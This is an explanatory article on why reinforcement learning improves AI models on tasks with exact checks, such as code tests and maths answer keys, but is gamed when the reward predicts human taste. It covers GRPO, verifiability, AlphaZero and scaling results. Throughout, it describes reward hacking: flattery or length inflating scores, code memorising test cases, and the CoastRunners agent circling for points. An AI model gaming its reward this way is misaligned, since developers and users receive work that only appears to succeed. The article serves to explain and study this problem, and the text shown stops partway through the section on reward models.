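# Why reinforcement learning works well on tasks with objective checks and is gamed on tasks judged by taste

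## What makes a task verifiable, and how does training use the check?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, some procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The score is the only information the algorithm gets about which attempts were good, so the result of training depends heavily on where the score comes from.

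Suppose a retailer asks a model for a short piece of code that rewrites American dates in the European order, and for a kind-sounding reply to a customer whose parcel has gone missing. A programmer has supplied twenty tests for the code, each of which runs it on one date and compares the output with the right answer. A computer can run all twenty in under a second, and nobody will argue about the results. No such test exists for the reply. The retailer can ask people what they think of it, or train another model to predict what people would think and use the prediction as the score.

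A common argument in AI development builds on this difference. When a check is accurate and inexpensive, developers can run it millions of times, and a model can hardly raise its score except by getting better at the task, so more computing power makes the model more skilled. When the score stands in for taste or tone, the model may learn to raise it through flattery or sheer length, and when developers penalise that fault and train again, another one appears. Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a 2026 reference book on the subject, that "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it". Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable", and for that reason dictated the first seven chapters instead of having a model draft them, but left the diagrams and equations to models.

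### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces different outputs on different tries. Training exploits that variety. One step of it runs as follows:

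1. The training program picks a prompt, such as the request for the date function.
2. The policy produces several rollouts, each a complete attempt from prompt to final result.
3. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that the tokens in better rollouts become more probable and those in worse rollouts less so.

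The next step starts from the changed policy, so the attempts change as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives some evidence that this matters. It compares a model trained on correct answers sampled from the original model with one trained on correct answers sampled afresh from the model as it improved. The two did about equally well early on, but the second was clearly ahead later. But using fresh attempts also requires a scoring procedure that correctly scores outputs nobody had seen when it was built.

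DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, which is more than any team of people could have graded. Instead, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against prepared tests. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

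### One update, worked through

DeepSeek's models use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods train an extra network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others from the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

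advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Take eight attempts at the date function, of which two pass every test and six fail at least one. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, much as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives an answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The mean is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Each pass lies 0.75 from the mean and each failure 0.25, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. (The calculation divides by the number of rollouts, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

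In the simplest version of the method, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A pointless comment in a passing function gets +1.73, the same as the line that solved the problem, and a good line in a failing function gets −0.58. This is crude, but over thousands of groups, pointless comments appear in both passing and failing functions, so their credit roughly cancels, while the line that solves the problem appears mostly in passing ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer variant that scores each step of the reasoning, which requires a way to judge steps.

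Two mechanisms keep an update from going too far. Clipping limits the credit for moving a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a favoured token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further credit from that batch once it reaches 0.12. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. KL divergence measures this drift and is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

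Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. If all eight pass, the advantages are again 0. Either way, the attempts provide no information about which way to move the policy. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of accuracy-based rewards on hard problems, where most rollouts score 0. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no success. With groups of 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the figure falls to about 53%.

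Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Questions that the policy almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly have a small standard deviation, so they produce larger advantages. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if four pass, each gets +1.00.

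The same division can magnify small differences between scores for the kind reply. If a model trained to predict human opinion scores two replies at 0.72 and six at 0.70, the mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the function. GRPO therefore pushes equally hard whether the higher score reflects working code or just an extra exclamation mark.

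### Verifiers, reward models and Goodhart's law

The reward for the date function comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result meets a stated condition. Test suites, proof checkers and the rules of chess are all verifiers. The Allen Institute for AI named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). In an older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model. Developers train this model on human judgements, typically choices between two outputs, to predict which output people would prefer.

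The two methods have nearly everything else in common. *Tulu 3* keeps the RLHF objective and swaps one term. Both methods maximise

reward − β × (drift from the reference model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts. In RLHF the reward is the reward model's prediction, and in RLVR it is the verifier's result. A difference in how the two turn out is therefore likely to have something to do with the score.

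DeepSeek's engineers used both kinds of reward to build R1, the successor to R1-Zero. They did not use trained reward models for mathematics, code and logic, because they had seen them lead to reward hacking in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. For general requests, where they had no rule to apply, the engineers did use reward models, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. These choices are good evidence of what experienced engineers expect from the two kinds of score, though they are design decisions and not a controlled comparison.

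Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving, or while harming, what the score stands for. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in training. Developers' actual goal is too complex to compute, so they train against a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. At the start, outputs with high proxy scores tend to be good. Strong training then moves the policy towards unusual outputs that were rare in the data behind the proxy, where the score begins to track surface features. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary letters that an apology goes with kindness. Ordinary letters do not contain five apologies, so the model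 could not learn from them that five are worse than one.

Verifiers are proxies too. A function could pass all twenty tests by storing the twenty test dates with their answers, and it would then fail on other dates. Wang and colleagues stress a related problem in RLVR: when the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess with made-up reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. They conclude that RLHF and RLVR share one structural flaw. That seems right, but the argument about verifiable tasks depends on the size of the gap between the reward and the intended goal, which their conclusion leaves open in each case. More and better tests can narrow that gap considerably for the date function, but it is much less clear what would narrow it for kindness.

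An exact measurement can also be a loose proxy for the goal. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the engineers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. A program can compute that share exactly, but the engineers wanted readable reasoning, and keeping to one language is only part of readability. The reward also made the model slightly worse at its tasks, which the engineers accepted because people preferred the result.

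### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

The best-known statement of the optimistic half of the argument comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, yet anyone can see within minutes whether the site works. "Verifier's law" then holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

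- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the check has low noise, meaning that its result follows the real quality of the solution closely;
- the reward is continuous, so that solutions to one problem can be ranked from better to worse.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve system has worked on this problem. Most benchmarks lack the fifth property because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions yields a graded score. Wei explains the law by saying that these properties let a network take many training steps and get a lot of information from each. The GRPO arithmetic gives this some support, since a group of identical rewards provides no training signal.

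"Proportional" should not be taken literally, as Wei gives no unit for either quantity. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far, but this evidence is weaker than it first looks. Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-verify tasks rarely become benchmarks, the record of solved benchmarks supports the claim that training works on verifiable tasks but gives almost no evidence about how AI does on the rest.

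Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches a similar view in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, by asking whether an AI can practise a task. The post sets three conditions. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from the same point, efficient, so that many attempts are possible, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. Karpathy compares this with the computing of the 1980s, which automated work that a programmer could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Trained networks can automate a task if a good result can be recognised. On tasks that fail the conditions, an AI has to improve by imitating human examples or by carrying over skill from tasks that meet them. A month later, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage that developers had added to training that year.

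The date function and the kind reply compare like this:

| Condition | Date function with twenty tests | Kind reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good (Wei) | Yes | Partial; readers differ |
| Fast check (Wei) | Under a second | A minute for a reader, far less for a reward model |
| Many checks at once (Wei) | Yes | Only with a reward model or similar |
| Low noise (Wei) | Yes, if the tests cover enough cases | Doubtful, above all for unusual replies |
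| Graded score (Wei) | Share of tests passed | Any scale the developer likes |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes, if no real customer is involved |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes, by a reward model |

With a reward model in place, the kind reply meets all of Karpathy's conditions and most of Wei's. It falls short on agreement and noise, which concern whether the score is right, while the other conditions concern how much the model can practice. A developer can therefore train a model on kindness as intensively as on code. That intensity is part of the problem, because the training optimizes for a score that may be wrong. Alongside mathematics and code, Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos. A website can measure that time to the second and increase it very effectively, whether or not viewers are glad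 afterwards.

A task can be easy to check but hard to practise. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why AI had been slow to learn to operate ordinary websites, even though it is easy to tell whether an order went through. The piece's answer is that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand identical copies of a code repository, but they cannot all try the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Engineers can build replicas of popular sites, but this takes considerable labour. Patel also mentions gaps in the models' training on images and video, so a lack of grindability may not be the only cause of the slow progress. Still, the example is a problem for any version of the law based only on how easy a task is to check.

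### Why some tasks resist checking

Hard-to-verify tasks differ in ways that affect what developers can do about them, though people often treat them as a single class. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because nobody has settled on the goal from tasks that have a clear goal but whose success is hard to establish. The second group itself includes different kinds of tasks.

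Some tasks can be checked, but only with a lot of work. Confirming every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and checking some sums, such as that of two 900-digit numbers, takes about as much work as computing them. Money and preparation both help. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases spare a reviewer from reading code line by line. Somebody has to prepare the key or the tests in advance, but they can then be used to check any number of attempts.

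Other tasks take a long time to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A business plan or a legal strategy also succeeds or fails eventually, and developers could in principle record the outcome and train on it, but there are few such outcomes. No one can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it.

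Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on the model. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports giving 12 models, released over three years, the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The oldest models were so far from a correct result that an automatic check would have had nothing to score, and the task would have seemed unverifiable. Later models got close enough for a check to be informative. This is a larger-scale version of the all-failures group. A single task is weak evidence for a general trend, but it suggests caution about declaring a type of work permanently out of reach.

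Disputed tasks are harder to verify because they may have no correct answer. Ten people may split evenly on whether a reply to an upset customer is kind or merely gushing, without any of them being wrong. The average of their votes can be useful, but it describes the group of readers more than the reply.

Finally, some results are easy to fake. A reviewer who tries a program on a few inputs will catch most honest mistakes but cannot confirm that the program never fails, because a flaw can appear only on inputs the reviewer did not try. Ordinary experience is a poor guide to this risk, since most work that people check was not selected for its ability to pass the check. Reinforcement learning selects for that ability over millions of attempts. The kind reply is quick to read and judge, so spending more money or time on the check would not improve it much. But readers disagree about it, and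 the outward signs of kindness (an apology, the customer's first name, a warm closing line) are easy to produce whether or not anyone has looked for the parcel.

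## Why does an exact check let more computing power buy better results?

Suppose the retailer now needs a harder function, one that reads dates typed in any of forty styles, and the model writes a correct one only twice in a hundred attempts. One attempt is nearly worthless. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

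1 − (1 − p)^k

because all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Thirty-five attempts give slightly better than even odds, and 228 give 99%.

The extra attempts help the retailer only if something can identify a correct one. A test suite can run all hundred functions and keep one that passes. Without the tests, the retailer would have to pick a function at random and would be right 2% of the time, no better than with a single attempt, even though it had paid for a hundred. The check also has to be accurate. If the tests passed one in every fifty wrong functions (a false accept), about half of the functions that passed would be wrong.

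Voting can sometimes replace a check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when the engineers sampled several answers per problem and took the most common. This works when the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely at p = 0.02, and when a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is hard with kind replies to a customer because two of them will almost never match word for word.

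This kind of search has diminishing returns. Going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the chance of success from 87% to 98%, and the retailer must pay for all of them again on the next task. Training changes p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If it raises p from 0.02 to 0.20, ten attempts give an 89% chance of success. Developers pay for the training once, and the improvement stays in the model's weights, so it also benefits a later user who asks for one function and has no tests.

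### Games, where the rules supply the score

The game-playing programs of the 2010s combined search and training most fully. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began with random moves and had no human games to copy. Its training repeated a loop:

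1. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result.
2. A tree search simulates continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much, and it produces a better set of move probabilities.
3. The program chooses moves for both players this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
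4. An update moves the network's estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those of the search.

Search finds better moves than the network could alone, and training teaches the network to suggest such moves directly. The next games use the updated network, so their searches start from better suggestions. This is the same exchange as raising p from 0.02 to 0.20, repeated hundreds of thousands of times.

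DeepMind trained AlphaZero with 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. It used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained program won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. The programs ran on different hardware, so these matches don't show how much of the advantage came from the method. Still, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that it had learned which moves to examine.

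A computer can calculate the reward in chess in a tiny fraction of a second by applying the rules. Unusually, this reward matches the goal exactly, because the rules define winning. The program can also use the rules to work out the position after each move, so it can practise without a real board or a human opponent. Self-play probably helps too, by matching the program with an opponent of its own strength so that it neither wins nor loses every game.

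AlphaZero also uses a learned score. During a game, its search relies on the network's estimate of the result, which is a prediction, like a reward model's score. But if the network overrates some type of position, the program will steer towards it and lose, and later updates will lower the estimate. A reward model gets a comparable correction only when developers collect new human judgements. This suggests that a learned score is dangerous mainly when there is no real outcome to correct it.

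Developers can also pick the wrong score in a game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

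The game counted those points accurately, and further training could only have made the circling more efficient. An exact check therefore has to measure what the developers want, and measure it accurately. In this case, a person's rough opinion would have been a better guide than the exact count of points, and Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour.

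### Language models with answer keys

R1-Zero's training applied the same idea to written answers. Its reward added two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part came from the answer keys and tests, and the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The format part checked that the reasoning appeared between designated tags. DeepSeek's engineers did not reward the content of the reasoning, but over the run the model wrote longer answers and more often went back to check or reconsider earlier steps.

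*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for several intermediate versions of the model, which allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of reward. Each stage of reinforcement learning mostly improved what its reward measured. Between the first two versions, the engineers applied reinforcement learning aimed mainly at reasoning. AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the score on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added reward models for general requests. ArenaHard then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%, though much of the reasoning training was already done.

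The engineers trained the helpfulness reward model on preferences that another DeepSeek model gave when prompted in ArenaHard's format, so the benchmark closely resembled the training score. The ArenaHard jump therefore does not prove that people would have liked the answers that much more. The mathematics gains are easier to interpret because AIME answers are right or wrong regardless of any model's judgment.

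### Proposing and scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, the system behind the hexagon result, mainly uses search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it as a coding agent that pairs language models with automated evaluators. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the system to a form of encryption, it then repeats these steps:

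1. It draws existing programs from a database and puts them into prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the changed programs, and the evaluator scores and ranks them.
4. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, where the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator measures fitness. The system also keeps a variety of programs in its database, because one that scores slightly lower now may lead to a better one later.

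A system that keeps partial improvements needs far fewer attempts than one that starts over each time. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and each proposal has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one. If all ten had to appear together in one attempt, the chance would be one in a hundred billion billion. If the system keeps each improvement when it appears, it needs about 1,000 proposals on average. Real problems are seldom this simple, because some improvements raise the score only in combination. But the example shows why Wei lists a graded score among the properties that make a task easy to train on. If the evaluator reported only "finished" or "not finished", the system would get the same result after four improvements as after none.

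Wei also observes that AlphaEvolve can "overfit", which means doing well on the problems it practised and badly on new ones. Machine-learning researchers normally worry about this, but it does not matter if the aim is to solve one valuable open problem. The evaluator only has to score solutions to that problem correctly, which is much easier than correctly scoring responses to every request a customer might make.

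The evaluator still takes work to build. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematical experts used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide the system towards valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw early results. This work can be worthwhile if the system reuses the evaluator often enough, since checking one more program may cost only a fraction of a cent. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that Google has deployed the resulting algorithms in critical parts of its infrastructure.

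### How much more computing power buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the return on computing power in RLVR, with experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They trained mostly on mathematics problems and tracked the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

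R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the computing power spent, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours. Four successive doublings of the computing raise it to 46.7%, 52.0%, 55.6% and 57.6%. Each doubling requires twice as much additional computing as the one before and adds fewer percentage points.

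The real curves were predictable enough to plan with. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later measurements followed it closely. They also found that the ceiling depends on engineering as well as on the check. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them had limited the model's performance. Greater precision in the network's last layer raised the projected ceiling from 52% to 61% with the same problems and verifier.

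Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported steady gains for a model in commercial use. The success rate on training tasks grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. This held whether success meant solving a task in a single attempt or at least once in sixteen attempts. Accuracy also rose on tasks not in the training set.

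The best-documented scaling test of 2026 is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. They trained one copy of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted an S-curve and a logarithmic curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. Both curves predicted the mathematics scores well, but their predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the other began to level off, as the S-curve predicts.

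*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments. The curves from Khatri, Cheng and their colleagues are therefore best read as describing particular models on particular kinds of problem. They also come only from training on verifiable tasks, so they cannot show by themselves that the same computing power would have improved results less with a less exact check.

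### Why retries must be cheap and identical

A check is useful only if there are attempts for it to score, so Patel asks for tasks to be grindable as well as verifiable. Patel's main example is computer use. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had been a three-minute checkout on a live website that allowed only one at a time, they would have taken about thirty years. A thousand copies of the site would have cut that to eleven days.

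Every attempt must start from the same state because GRPO learns by comparing attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to buy a lamp, and the shop sells its last one after the third. The other five attempts fail however well the model handles the page, and GRPO makes their good steps less probable. In a replica of the shop, the engineers can restore the stock before each attempt, so differences in reward come from what the model did.

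Some tasks, such as winning an election or a court case, can't be replicated for training, so a model would have to learn from a few real outcomes. People can do this, but Patel estimates that models in training learn only about a millionth as much per example as humans do.

Evidence from DeepSeek supports the condition that checks be fast. Software engineering tasks had tests, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that evaluating each attempt took too long for the engineers to apply reinforcement learning widely to them, and that R1 was therefore not much better than its predecessor on such tasks. Engineering can ease this limit, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can write faithful copies of websites themselves.

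A developer could also hope that skill from grindable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Patel describes this as the main bet of the AI labs and considers its outcome an open question. In a small-scale test, Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same mathematics problems moved the performance of a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. Success in mathematics did not reliably predict performance on those tasks.

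### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

RLVR might teach a model new ways of solving problems, or it might make the model more likely to choose good methods it already had. Researchers can use the search formula to test this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original, or base, model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

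*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

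Suppose, for example, that the base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and with 256 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves eight of them half the time and the other two never. Pass@1 has risen to 40%, but pass@256 has dropped to 80%. Training favoured the methods that earned rewards most often, and the two lost problems needed rarer methods.

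Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since hundreds of attempts give many chances to reach a correct number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. However, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's answers solved more problems than its base at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR of the time worked within the limits of the base model, but said that longer training or better exploration might change that.

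Later experiments found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues usually saw the same pattern, in which pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from about a third to about half. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly hid the gains. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from continued practice on problems that the model already solves.

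Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 against 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it picks strategies it already has.

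The best evidence for new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming tasks that the base model did not solve in any of its samples. Ordinary RLVR gets no signal when every sample fails. Training therefore began by rewarding the share of tests that each program passed, which gave the model something to improve, although it still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks completely. Training then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose steeply until the model solved nearly all of the tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) overcame the same lack of signal by mixing in easier versions of the problem, without changing the algorithm.

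Both remedies depend on the quality of the check or the choice of problems, and neither needs a human example of the solution. They also suggest that "already present" and "new" abilities are less distinct than people in the dispute assume. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, and no realistic number of samples would reveal that it can. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Only its reliability has changed, but a user would reasonably say that the model had learned to do something new.

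Evidence from inside the models still suggests that training mainly improves reliability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and found that training changed their outputs but left those representations largely unchanged. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that RLVR improves the model's choices where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. Most of these results fit that view. However, the Yue and Cheng experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far from the systems that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026, and the balance between reliability and new behaviour may differ with much longer training.

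Reliability is itself valuable to the retailer. A base model that can solve a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who has a verifier and can pay for 256 attempts. RLVR uses the verifier during training so that the user does not need one later.

### When random rewards also raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the role of the check more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO and gave out rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. So on this model, nearly three quarters of the gain required no information about which answers were right.

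Random rewards favour no answer on average, so something else in the training must have pushed the model in a consistent direction. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this push to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.90 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore stops common tokens from becoming much less likely without limiting how much more likely they can become, so the model's existing habits get stronger over many random updates.

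This model often wrote out its mathematical reasoning as program code, and it was more accurate when it did. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that the share of such answers rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which did not share this pattern, gained little or got worse.

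Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the text the model first learned from included benchmark problems. Almost any training might then help it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers inside the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it assumes that a question answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards was leaked, and a shift towards code could produce the same change.

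*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that is not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Less variety helps if the model settles on a good method, but the model can also settle just as firmly on a poor one, so this effect cannot replace a real reward.

The two explanations are compatible, and either one weakens any claim about verifiers that rests only on Qwen2.5 models and familiar benchmarks. A rise in score after RLVR shows that the check caused the improvement only if random rewards don't produce a similar rise. The results in *RL Grokking Recipe* are harder to explain in either way, because the base model had no successful behavior to strengthen. The same is true of AlphaZero, which started from random moves. If coin tosses had decided its wins and losses, it could not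 have learned which moves were good.

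## What goes wrong when the reward is a prediction of human taste?

The retailer has no test for whether a reply is kind, so it can train the policy only against a reward model's predictions of what people would prefer. Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2024) called such a reward model "just a vibe check" and said developers cannot run RLHF for long because the policy quickly learns to game the reward model.

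### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number for a whole answer. To train it, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, connects those choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, the formula gives a 69% probability that a rater will choose A. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made more probable. It does this by reducing the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out. In this example, that quantity is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

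An answer's score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt, because adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction. The scores also reflect how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. A 60–40 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, whether the majority's preference was strong or slight.

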